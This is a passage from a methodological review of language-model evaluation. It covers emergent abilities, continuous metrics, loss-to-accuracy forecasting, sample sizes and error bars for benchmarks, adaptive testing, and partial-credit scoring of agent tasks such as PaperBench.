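The error is the largest value of −ln(p) among the tokens of an answer, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token when all the earlier tokens are correct. The researchers took the largest value because wrong digits are rare and an average would hide them. If a model gives four correct tokens a probability of 0.99 each and the fifth 0.05, the error is −ln(0.05), or about 3.0, while the average loss over the five tokens is about 0.6. The error changes continuously with the probabilities, but the runs still fell into two clusters.

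Training only one model per size may also explain some jumps. In the addition experiments, the share of runs that reached at least 20% accuracy rose gradually with model size, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. The most common result, however, jumped from failure to success. A single run at each size will probably give something close to the most common result, so a researcher may see a jump.

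Suppose the chance of success is 20, 40, 60 and 80% at four successive model sizes. If many researchers each train one model per size, 54% of them will see a single clean jump from failure to success, though at different sizes. Another 39% will see the ability appear and then vanish at a larger size. The rest will see only successes or only failures.

The one abrupt change in the distribution itself was the first appearance of successful runs, which came at three layers in one series of models and at a width of 128 in the other. These sizes seem to be the minimum capacity for the task, and they were well below those at which most runs succeeded. On a second task, counting, average accuracy fell and then rose again as the researchers widened the models. The average fell because fewer runs succeeded, while the accuracy of the successful runs rose throughout.

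Retraining a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers approximated it. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times with the smaller model and either 80 or 20 times with the larger one, as the paper gives both numbers. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some of the smaller models scored near 0% and the others 25% or more. These clusters remained when the researchers measured loss on MMLU, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). All the larger models scored around chance or better.

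Guessing earns 25% on MMLU, so the clusters differ mainly in whether a model gives a valid answer at all, rather than in how much it knows. Still, across 80 seeds, training loss formed one smooth cluster while loss on MMLU formed several, which suggests that two runs with nearly the same training loss can end up with different abilities.

If large models behave the same way, the best possible forecast is a probability that the ability will appear and an estimate of how strong it will be if it does. A developer that trains its largest model only once cannot avoid this limit by choosing another metric. The direct evidence comes from small models, so it is uncertain whether large ones behave this way.

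### Easy and hard questions that move in opposite directions

In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) tested 56 openly available models with a modified Brier score. For each question they calculated −(1 − p)², where p is the correct option's share of the total probability the model gives to the listed options. Unlike the ordinary Brier score, this score ignores how the model divides the remaining probability between the wrong options. Scores on a set of Persian questions improved smoothly, but scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench's arithmetic task still stalled and then rose sharply.

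To find out why, Wu and Lo sorted MMLU's questions into ten groups by how well models below the scale of the jump did on them. On the hardest questions, performance fell with scale and then recovered. On the easiest, it rose, fell and rose again. The early trends roughly cancelled out, as in the mixed test that Zhao described, and the average rose sharply once both groups were improving.

They suggest that some hard questions contain a trap that only fairly capable models fall into. One MMLU question asks where heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. The smaller models gave an average probability of 0.29 to an option that would be right without the "doesn't", and only 0.18 to the correct one.

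Sorting questions by the results of the same small models whose trends are then plotted risks circularity. A question that those models happened to get right goes into the easy group, and later models are then almost bound to look worse on it. But Wu and Lo applied the same procedure to three test sets without jumps, including ARC and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and the opposing trends did not appear. Selection alone is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern.

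They then tried to forecast each jump using only models below it. They divided the questions into three groups by difficulty, fitted separate curves to the easiest and hardest groups, averaged the two curves, and converted the result into accuracy. For MMLU, this method predicted the rise, while a standard S-shaped curve fitted to accuracy missed it. For arithmetic, the standard curve did reasonably well but missed the acceleration.

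So a gain can be sharp under a continuous metric and still forecastable, at least in hindsight. Wu and Lo knew where the jumps were and picked curve shapes to suit the trends they saw. Several other shapes gave poor forecasts, and one of the two shapes they tried for MMLU also failed when they left out the models closest to the jump. A fairer test would be to publish a forecast before anyone has trained the larger models.

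### Smooth scores as forecasts of other scores

A smooth curve is useful to a planner only if it is informative about the outcome the planner cares about. LaMDA's cross-entropy loss improved steadily, but Wei and colleagues had no straightforward way to use it to predict when the model's task scores would rise.

Edit distance can have the same problem. Wu and Lo compared it with exact match on a BIG-Bench word-unscrambling task. Edit distance improved steadily and then levelled off, while exact match stayed low and later jumped. The two metrics were only weakly related, and edit distance did not reliably separate easy questions from hard ones. A model can get closer to the right string of letters without getting closer to finding the word. This is a single task, and edit distance may well be more informative for arithmetic, where each correct digit is a real part of the answer.

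Wu and Lo also found the trade-off between continuous metrics that Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues had described. The jump in arithmetic disappeared when they used the raw probability of the correct answer, without dividing it by the total probability of the listed options, but this raw probability was less closely related to accuracy.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how well continuous metrics forecast which text is best to train a model on. They trained 1,050 models, one for every combination of 25 text collections, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. They then compared the collections in pairs and measured how often small models identified the one that would give the more accurate 1-billion-parameter model. Ranking the collections by the accuracy of 150-million-parameter models was right about 80% of the time, compared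 with 50% for guessing.

Continuous metrics let the researchers pick the better collection from much smaller experiments. They were right more than 80% of the time on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests, using 0.01% of the compute needed for the large models. The gain was greatest in programming, where small models solve so few problems that their accuracy provides almost no information.

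Magnusson and colleagues found that, on two mathematics tests, small models' scores on continuous metrics were hardly better than guessing at predicting which large model would be more accurate. The predictions were right more than 80% of the time only when the large models were also scored by the probability of the correct answer, instead of by accuracy. A planner who saw only the smooth curves for mathematics could not have known that they were poor predictors of accuracy.

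The results also raise doubts about what the raw probabilities measure. The total probability of all the listed options, right and wrong, was about as good a predictor as the probability of the correct one. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this total may reflect how familiar a model is with the subject. Familiarity is a useful sign when a model is too small to answer the questions, but less so later. As the small models approached the size of the large ones, accuracy tended to overtake both raw probabilities as a predictor. The best metric therefore depends on how far ahead the forecaster is looking, which is a reason not to require the same one in every study.

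All of this concerns predicting which of two models will be better. A method can do that well and still be far off in predicting how good either model will be.

### Predicting accuracy from loss

Forecasters often predict a large model's accuracy in two steps. They first predict its loss from its size or training compute, which usually works well, and then convert the loss into accuracy using a curve fitted to smaller models. The curve is often logistic, which means it starts near chance, rises and levels off.

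Work before 2025 gave some reason for optimism about the second step. Du and colleagues found that loss predicted scores regardless of model size, and Gadre and colleagues reported that a simple formula linked loss to average performance over many tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined each of the 46 tasks from Gadre and colleagues' study separately. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse, changed direction, jumped, was too noisy to extrapolate, or showed no trend. Average performance can therefore scale predictably with loss even when performance on most of the individual tasks does not.

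Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of text used to measure loss can reverse a conclusion. They compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, by their scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models seemed to reach good scores sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed to do so when it was measured on computer code. The models and their CoQA scores were the same in both comparisons. Two teams that both report "loss" may therefore disagree about which training text is better only because they measured loss on different passages.

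The trend also depends on the experimental setup. On CommonsenseQA, performance changed direction in one research project and followed a clean trend in another that used a different number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one project's results showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The underlying data came from only two projects, and Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice. Better methods might make more tasks predictable.

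Later work has narrowed the claim for loss without overturning it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that loss continues to match capability across changes in model size, architecture and the way text is divided into tokens, as long as the training data stays the same. This extends the result of Du and colleagues, who had kept the architecture and tokens fixed in their own training runs. It also fits Lourie and colleagues' finding that the relationship changes when the training data does. *Small-Scale Experiments* concludes that choosing metrics carefully can reduce irregular scaling but not eliminate it.

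Compute is also an unreliable horizontal axis when the training data varies. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out that models trained on different text can perform differently after the same amount of computation. Companies usually train on different text, so a chart that places their models on one curve is least reliable for comparing models from different companies, which is the comparison that interests most readers.

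One response is to stop predicting from a single average loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticises logistic curves for assuming that the average contains all the relevant information and that every task follows the same shape. It proposes training a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy from its loss on each token and its past test scores. The network gives a range of likely accuracies instead of one figure, which suits abilities that appear in some training runs and not in others. But other researchers can apply the method to a published model only if its developer releases the token-level losses, which a shared headline metric would not include.

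## How many questions a scaling claim needs

A short test can make small models' scores useless for forecasting how larger models will perform. A small model may succeed so rarely on a hard task that it scores zero, and its score on an easier task may be too imprecise to show whether the next model is better.

### Success rates too low to see

The resolution of an evaluation is the smallest difference in success rate that it can detect. For an all-or-nothing metric, Schaeffer and colleagues take this to be 1 divided by the number of questions. A 100-question test has a resolution of one percentage point, because each correct answer adds that much to a model's score.

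Suppose a model's true accuracy is 0.0003, or about 3 correct answers in 10,000. The chance that it gets at least one answer right on a test of n questions is

1 − (1 − 0.0003)^n

A model that answers about 0.03% of questions correctly has about a 3% chance of getting at least one right on a 100-question test, so it would score zero on 97% of such tests. The chance rises to 26% with 1,000 questions and reaches 95% with about 10,000.

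A zero is therefore weak evidence that an ability is absent. As a rule of thumb, a score of zero on n questions rules out only success rates above 3/n, with 95% confidence. A model that scores 0 out of 100 could have a true success rate of almost 3%. If it had that rate on every question, 100 attempts at a single question would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one correct answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by generating extra questions for the two arithmetic tasks on which they had rescored GPT-3, keeping exact match as the metric. All four models scored above chance on both tasks, and their accuracy improved smoothly with size. Researchers can therefore keep an all-or-nothing metric and still detect weak abilities if they use enough questions. A computer can easily generate sums, but questions in most other subjects are harder to produce.

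Adding questions to a test does not make the curve look smoother on a chart with a linear vertical axis. An increase from 0.03% to 3% is a hundredfold improvement, but it is almost invisible next to a later rise from 3% to 77%. It shows clearly only on a logarithmic axis, where every tenfold increase takes up the same height.

### The margin of error on a score

Much recent work on error bars for language models builds on Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from an imaginary, infinite pool of similar questions. A different sample would have produced a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures how much scores typically vary between samples. For a test that marks each answer right or wrong, it is

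standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error. If researchers drew many test sets and put this margin around each score, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true accuracy.

| Questions | Standard error at 50% accuracy (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 | ±17.9 |
| 100 | 5.0 | ±9.8 |
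| 500 | 2.2 | ±4.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | ±3.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | ±1.0 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. On a 30-question test, two successive models with true accuracies of 45% and 50% could easily score 37% and 60%, which looks like a jump, or 53% and 43%, which looks like a decline.

The formula fails near zero. If a model gets every question wrong, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the score were certain. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative from 1927, gives a range of 0 to 3.7% for a score of 0 out of 100.

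### Comparing two models

A scaling claim usually concerns the difference between two scores, which is less certain than either score because both can be off. If two models answer separate sets of questions, the number each needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference between equal models to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. Telling 50% from 52% takes about 9,800 questions per model, while telling 40% from 60% takes only about 95. A short test can therefore confirm a large gain, but it takes a much longer one to tell whether the models before that gain were improving slightly or not at all.

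Researchers need fewer questions if they give both models the same ones and compare the answers question by question, which is called paired comparison. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, cancel out. In an invented example, model A answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly and model B answers 520. If the two disagree on 300 questions, B wins 160 and A wins 140. Chance would typically produce a gap of about √300, or 17, so a lead of 20 could easily be chance. If they disagree on only 60, B wins 40 and A wins 20. The lead is still 20, but chance would typically produce a gap of only about 8, so B is probably better.

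Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many tests, the standard error of a paired difference was about the same as that of a single model's score. By that rule, telling 50% from 52% takes about 4,900 shared questions instead of 9,800 per model. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a similar saving in 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard. Pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a factor of 1.3 to 5.4, with a median of 2.15. (Kotawala presents the unpaired calculation as Miller's, but Miller's sample-size formula assumes pairing.)

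Paired comparison requires that both models answer the same questions and that someone publishes the item-level results. Two developers who publish only averages lose the reduction in questions that pairing allows, even if they used the same test. This is a practical argument for a common test set and a common record of item-level results, whatever metric the developers choose.

Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. That figure comes from an example in which the researcher wants to detect a 3-point difference, and the formula gives 969. But the example uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference between the two models' scores. With the stated correlation of 0.5, the variance should be 1/12, and the formula gives about 730 questions.

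More importantly, the example scores each question by the probability the model gives to the correct answer. If the models instead gave one randomly sampled answer per question, marked right or wrong, the same comparison would need about 3,600 questions, five times as many. So a continuous metric can partly replace a longer test. But Miller's method works only when the model answers without writing out its reasoning first and the researcher can see its probabilities.

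### Questions that come in groups

All these calculations assume that the questions are independent, but often they are not. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong, so the tenth question on a passage adds less information than the first on a new one.

Clustered standard errors account for this by adding up how strongly scores within each group vary together. When Miller applied them to results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP was 3.05 times the simple one, which makes DROP about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test like DROP. Researchers cannot work out the size of this effect from the number of questions alone, so they need to publish which questions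 belong together.

Translating or rewording existing questions enlarges a test quickly, but it adds less information than writing as many new ones, because a model that cannot solve a problem in English will often fail it in French too.

### How many leaderboard gaps are larger than the noise

Even tests with more than 10,000 questions often cannot distinguish between models ranked next to each other. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) introduces a free program for testing whether differences between models' scores are statistically significant, and applies it to nine models' scores on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o.

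Nine models make 36 pairs. If all nine were equally good, a 5% threshold would still flag almost two pairs as different on average, so Chandrahas used a stricter threshold. After this correction, each of the three gaps had a p-value of 0.065, just above the usual limit of 0.05. By a simple unpaired calculation, each gap would have passed if it had been the only comparison.

The item-level results for these models were not public, so Chandrahas built artificial ones from the average scores and could not use paired comparison. With the real data, some of the three gaps might have been significant.

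Kotawala used item-level results to check whether each test had enough questions to give an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one reported. On the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, the tests had too few questions for 11 of 40 comparisons. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, but that was too few for four of the nine gaps between neighbours in its top ten, and for six when Kotawala treated questions from the same subject as a group. In another case, Google's Gemma 7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B differed by 0.46 points on HellaSwag, which has about 10,000 questions, roughly half the number needed for a gap that size. The models may still differ in ability, but HellaSwag is too short to establish it reliably.

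### More answers or more questions

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Researchers can reduce this source of error by collecting several answers to each question and averaging the scores. This does nothing about the other source of error, which is that the test contains only some of the questions it could have contained. In Miller's formula, the variance of a score is

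variance = (V + S / K) / n

Here V measures how much the model's chance of success varies between questions, S measures how much its answers vary on the same question, K is the number of answers per question, and n is the number of questions. Increasing K shrinks only the second term, while increasing n shrinks both.

The table uses Miller's example of a test where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, so V is 1/12 and S is 1/6.

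| Questions | Answers per question | Total answers | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | ±9.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | ±6.2 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ±5.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | ±3.1 |

Asking a model 1,000 different questions once each gives half the margin of error of asking it 100 questions ten times each. With only 100 questions, the margin never falls below 5.7 points, however often they are repeated.

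Repeating questions is more useful in a paired comparison between similar models. Such models tend to struggle with the same questions, so pairing removes much of the variation between questions, and most of what remains comes from randomness in the answers. In Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models had to differ by about 11 points to be distinguished by an unpaired test. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and pairing with repeated answers reduced it to between 2 and 4.

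Making the model less random is not a good substitute. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's probabilities of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the model always gives its more probable answer, it is certain to get each question either right or wrong. This triples V from 1/12 to 1/4, and a researcher can no longer reduce the error by collecting more answers to the same questions.

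When a researcher runs a test several times, the spread of the scores measures only the randomness of the answers. Wang raises this problem with the confidence intervals published with Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks for AI agents. The intervals are appropriate for a reader who cares about those exact tasks, as one might with a list of famous open problems, but too narrow for a reader who wants to know how the agent would do on similar tasks.

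### PassUntil

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, used repeated answers to detect very low success rates without writing new questions. Their method, PassUntil, handles one question at a time:

1. The model generates an answer at random, according to its probabilities.
2. A program checks the answer.
3. If fewer than r answers have passed so far, the model tries again.
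4. Once r answers have passed, the researchers note the total number of attempts, K, and estimate the success rate as r/K.

They had the model attempt each question until it gave r correct answers, with r set to 1 or 2, and stopped after about 100,000 attempts if it kept failing. If r is 2 and the second correct answer comes on the 5,000th attempt, the model's estimated chance of answering that question correctly is 2/5,000, or 0.0004. The score on the whole test is the average of these estimates.

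Hu and colleagues prove that r/K is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the success rate that would make the observed number of attempts most probable. But when r is this small, r/K is too high on average, because an early lucky success has a large effect. If a model's true success rate is 0.0003, r/K averages about 0.0024 when r is 1 and about 0.0006 when r is 2. A larger r would reduce the bias but require more attempts.

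To test whether low success rates can predict higher ones, the researchers trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the largest one's success rate on HumanEval. They assumed that the success rate on each question would follow the curve

success rate = exp(−c × N^−α)

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are positive constants. This has the same form as the exact-match curve of Schaeffer and colleagues, and it becomes a straight line when ln(−ln(success rate)) is plotted against ln N. For questions that small models almost never got right, the researchers also used the loss on the correct answer. They predicted a success rate of 0.05987, and the measured rate was 0.05990.

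That was the best of four forecasts made in this way. The other three missed by 1.7%, 2.9% and 19% of the measured value. A simpler method, which fitted one line to the average scores, missed the first figure by 9%. The largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest, a much shorter extrapolation than the 26-fold gap in the GPT-3 experiment. The results are good evidence that rare successes help predict the next model's performance, but they do not show that forecasts remain accurate over large increases in scale.

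Some tasks did not follow the line even with better resolution. Hu and colleagues also tested eight BIG-Bench tasks in which a model has to work out an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five, success grew faster than the formula predicts, which they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, some small models never succeeded even with 100,000 attempts per question. A forecaster who fitted the formula to the small models would have underestimated the larger ones on the first five tasks, even though the curves were smooth and no score was wrongly recorded as zero.

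One popular explanation for emergent abilities is that a model must get every step of a multi-step task right. Hu and colleagues prove that if each step follows the formula, growth would slow over time relative to the formula, not speed up. They suggest instead that a model has several mechanisms for solving a task, and that a faster-improving one eventually takes over. Curves based on this idea fit the data better, but Hu and colleagues did not look for the mechanisms inside the models.

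The evidence for accelerated emergence comes from only 20 questions per task. PassUntil can measure a model's success on those questions very precisely, but it cannot show that a different 20 questions would give the same curve.

PassUntil also fails on multiple-choice tests. A model that guesses among four options passes a quarter of the time, so a correct answer is not a sign of ability. A researcher would need about 59,000 answers to tell a success rate of 25.5% from a guessing rate of 25%. When guesses almost never succeed, a few correct answers are enough to show an ability. Lucky guesses can be a problem even on a free-answer task, such as naming a film from a string of emoji. Hu and colleagues had to guard against them on that task by removing films whose titles are common words, such as *It*.

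### Errors that more questions leave in place

Adding questions or answers does not reduce the error that comes from how researchers run and grade the test. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines this error in tests where another language model judges the answers. Some judges are stricter than others, so if a researcher uses only one, its strictness affects every score, and the effect does not average out as the test grows.

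Suppose that judges' strictness varies with a standard deviation of 3 points and that a model's accuracy is about 50%. With one judge and 500 questions, the simple formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points, while the full formula gives 3.7. With 10,000 questions, the simple formula gives 0.5 and the full one gives 3.0, so the simple formula makes the larger test look far more precise than it is. In Messing's simulations, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of questions grew.

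Messing measured how much judges and their instructions affected scores, using three judges on 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety test. Overall differences between judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements over particular items accounted for another 17%. The wording of their instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. In this application and one on political ideology, the simple standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Using three prompts and three judges would have cut the standard error on the safety test by about half without adding questions.

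On MMLU, which needs no judge because it has an answer key, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, and prompt wording under 3%. Adding questions is therefore the right first step on a test like MMLU. Accuracy still ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt wordings. If that 1.4-point spread held on the full exam, it would exceed the 95% margin of error from its 14,000 questions, which is about 0.6 points at this accuracy.

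A shared judge and a shared prompt would remove some of this error from comparisons, since a strict judge lowers every model's score. They would not help if the judge favours one model's style. A shared prompt can also produce a ranking that holds only for that wording, and every research team would then repeat the same mistake. Testing with several prompts and judges takes more computation, but it shows when a result depends on the choice of prompt or judge.

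### What a larger test costs

A scaling study has to test every model on every new question. In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) analysed results from 6,612 saved versions of the small models that Magnusson and colleagues had trained. Each version had answered 37,682 multiple-choice questions, for a total of about 249 million answers.

A multiple-choice question takes little computation, but an AI agent may work on one software task for hours. Distinguishing a score of 50% from one of 52% takes 4,900 shared tasks. At an assumed $20 a run, those tasks would cost $98,000 per model, or almost $1 million for a scaling curve with ten models. Some tests also need an environment for the agent to act in, such as a simulated company with its own files and websites.

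Wang notes that leading agent tests often have fewer than 1,000 tasks, and suspects that people accept this because the tasks are hard to solve by guessing. A single solution to an important open problem would be convincing evidence. But if all of a test's tasks are that hard, most models will fail every one and the researcher will learn almost nothing. Once some models succeed on some tasks, the ordinary margins of error apply. Wang suggests that smaller, harder tests will need to yield more information per task than pass or fail.

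Writing good questions also takes expert time. If a specialist needs four hours to write and check each question, 1,000 questions take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Long tasks take even longer to design and try out on people. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has few that are long enough to challenge the newest models.

Questions written in a rush can put wrong answers in the answer key, and adding more questions of the same quality does not fix this. If 3% of the key is wrong, a perfect model will score about 97% however long the test is. These errors hardly matter when models score 40%, but near the top of the scale they can hide real progress or create a false plateau. A researcher may therefore gain more from checking 500 questions than from adding 500 unchecked ones.

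Questions can also leak into the text that developers use to train models. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50%, but it has memorised the answers to a tenth of the test. It will score about 55%, and the standard error will not reflect the inflation. Leaks especially distort scaling curves, because newer models have had more chances to train on the questions and larger models can memorise more. Keeping questions secret can limit the damage, but then outsiders cannot check the answer key or examine complete item-level results. Releasing old questions after replacing them would allow some checking, but would require writing new questions indefinitely.

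### Choosing fewer questions

Because of these costs, many researchers argue for fewer, better-chosen questions. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on shortening tests. On some popular tests, including MMLU and the mathematics test GSM8K, fewer than 20% of the questions can give results close to those of the full set. This is possible because many questions measure the same thing, and because there are some that every model gets right and some that every model gets wrong.

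One way to choose the questions uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, z, and a discrimination, d, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−d(θ − z)))

When questions have a discrimination of 1, a model with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance of answering correctly at difficulty 1, 88% at difficulty −1 and 2% at difficulty 5. A question is most informative when the chance is 50%, because the result is then hardest to predict. By the theory's measure, the question of difficulty 1 is about 14 times as informative as the one of difficulty 5.

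Adaptive testing chooses each question based on the model's answers so far. Researchers first estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every question from the results of earlier models. Each time a new model answers a question, a program updates its estimate of the model's ability and selects the next question that would be most informative at that ability. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) cites one such system, ATLAS, which reportedly needed substantially fewer questions without losing precision in its ability estimates.

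Truong and colleagues applied the method to scaling curves. They estimated the properties of the questions from models trained on five text collections, then tested models trained on twenty others with 50 questions from each of ten benchmarks. This cut the number of questions from 37,682 to 500, or by 98.7% (the paper says 99.9%). They scored models by the probability of the correct answer, and measured how well small models predicted which text collection would produce the most accurate larger model.

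On three of the ten benchmarks, including MMLU, the short test did as well as the best conventional method using all the questions. On four others, it did better than every alternative. On the remaining three, BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, it showed no useful trend. The questions in those three have nearly the same difficulty and discrimination, so there was little to gain from selecting particular ones.

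The approach needs results from earlier models, and its difficulty estimates may not hold under a different prompt or for a new kind of model. Ling and colleagues report that random selection can do about as well as more complex methods when new models are much more capable than the earlier ones. Wang doubts that item response theory suits language models, because their answers vary so much that a few questions cannot give a reliable signal. Truong and colleagues avoid much of this variation by using probabilities, but outsiders often cannot obtain them.

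How many tasks researchers can skip also depends on the decision that the test has to support. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed published results from agent tests to see how much of each test was needed to reach the same verdict on which of two agents was better. Huang required error rates of at most 5%, a fair spread of tasks, and a verdict in at least 75% of comparisons. AppWorld, in which agents operate everyday apps, needed only 15% of its tasks, and the customer-service test tau-bench needed 25%. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, needed 90%, and a related set, SWE-bench Lite, did not meet the requirements even with 95%.

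Those last two figures partly reflect how strict the target was. Huang counted an agent as better even if it led by a single task, which is far too small a lead on 500 tasks to show a real difference. SWE-bench Lite needed fewer tasks when an agent had to lead by 5 or 10 points to count as better. Reproducing every result of the full test is not worthwhile if many of those results are noise.

A short test that ranks models correctly may still be inadequate for scaling curves, because the shape of a curve depends on the size of the gaps between models' scores. Ling and colleagues warn that a subset of questions can preserve the overall ranking while distorting those gaps. Adaptive tests also give different models different questions, which makes the models harder to compare directly and leaves fewer shared questions for paired comparison. To put the results on one scale, developers would need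 to agree on a standard question bank and standard estimates of each question's difficulty.

Emergent abilities pose the largest difficulty for adaptive tests. An adaptive test gives a weak model mostly easy questions, since hard ones would be uninformative, and then uses the formula to estimate the model's chance of answering the hard ones correctly. Truong and colleagues show that this can work by predicting scaling curves on the harder ARC Challenge from answers to ARC Easy alone. But the formula assumes that success on every question rises smoothly with one underlying ability. If an ability appeared suddenly and only on hard questions, researchers could not predict it from answers to the easy ones. To check for this, they still have to ask weak models enough hard questions to distinguish a very low success rate from zero.

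## Partial credit for long tasks, and when only full success counts

An AI agent can work on a task for hours and fail at the last step. An all-or-nothing metric gives that run a 0, the same as a run that went wrong in the first minute. Repeating the task many times would reveal rare successes, but long runs are expensive. Many researchers therefore give agents credit for completing part of a task.

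### How researchers award part of the marks

The simplest method is to list a task's milestones in advance and count how many the agent reaches. Someone has to decide what counts as reaching one, because an agent may take a route the designers did not expect. *DataClawBench* (2026), a test of financial data analysis, uses a language model to judge this from a record of the agent's work. A figure counts if it is within 1% of the expected value and the agent obtained it in the right context. If the agent reaches a late milestone, the judge can also credit the earlier ones it depends on. Suppose a task has five milestones, each depending on the one before, and the record clearly shows only the fourth. The agent gets credit for four under this rule, but only one if the judge needs direct evidence of each.

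Many tasks are not a single chain of steps, and some parts matter more than others. For these tasks, researchers can use a rubric, a list of requirements with a weight for each. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics to measure how well agents replicate AI research. The agent receives a machine-learning paper and must reproduce its results from scratch, without looking at the original code. The benchmark has 20 papers and 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements. Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from an author of the paper.

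Each rubric is a tree. The top stands for replicating the whole paper, the first branches are usually its main contributions, and these divide until an expert could check each requirement in less than 15 minutes. A language model marks every requirement at the ends of the branches, called leaves, as 1 or 0. The score of each branch is the weighted average of the scores directly below it:

branch score = sum of (weight × score) / sum of weights

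Repeating this calculation up the tree gives one score for the paper, and the average over the 20 papers is the benchmark score.

In an invented example, a paper has a main experiment with weight 3 and a follow-up with weight 1. Each experiment has three leaves: writing the code (weight 1), running it (weight 1) and matching the published results (weight 2). Agent A writes and runs the code for the main experiment but gets the wrong results. It also writes the code for the follow-up but cannot run it. Agent B skips the main experiment and replicates the follow-up completely.

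| Agent | Weight for matching results | Main experiment | Follow-up | Whole paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 50% | 25% | 44% |
| B | 2 | 0% | 100% | 25% |
| A | 8 | 20% | 10% | 17.5% |
| B | 8 | 0% | 100% | 25% |

Agent A wins under the original weights, although it has replicated no results. If the weight for matching results rises from 2 to 8, agent B wins. An all-or-nothing metric would give both agents 0.

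PaperBench uses weights set by hand according to how important each requirement is rather than how hard it is, and experts could reasonably disagree about them. Every paper counts equally in the final average, but the rubrics range from 94 to 2,551 items (including the branches), so a typical item in the shortest rubric affects the benchmark score far more than one in the longest.

Starace and colleagues acknowledge that they could have graded agents on PaperBench only on whether they matched a paper's results, since that is what replication means. They also gave marks for writing and running code so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. A smooth scaling curve on PaperBench is therefore partly due to the rubric's design, just as a jump can be due to exact-match scoring.

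They also argue that focusing on the small number of papers can be misleading, because agents face thousands of requirements. But the requirements for one paper are related, like several questions about one passage, so they provide much less information than 8,316 separate tasks would.

### Comparing an agent's work with a person's

A partial score is hard to interpret without knowing what a skilled person would get. OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6% on three of the PaperBench papers, and people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one scored only 41.4% on the same papers after 48 hours of work. The model's score was therefore nearly two-thirds of theirs, although 26.6% on its own could be read as a quarter of expert performance. The comparison still favours the people, because their score is the best of three attempts at each paper, while the model's is an average over repeated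 runs.

Evaluators can also skip the rubric and ask people which of two pieces of work is better. This measures relative quality, while a completion rate measures how often the work is good enough to use. The difference matters in studies of how much remote work AI can automate, such as *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Suppose two agents each complete 2% of a set of freelance projects to a standard the client would accept, but reviewers prefer the second agent's work in 80% of direct comparisons. The comparisons show a large improvement that the completion rate doesn't.

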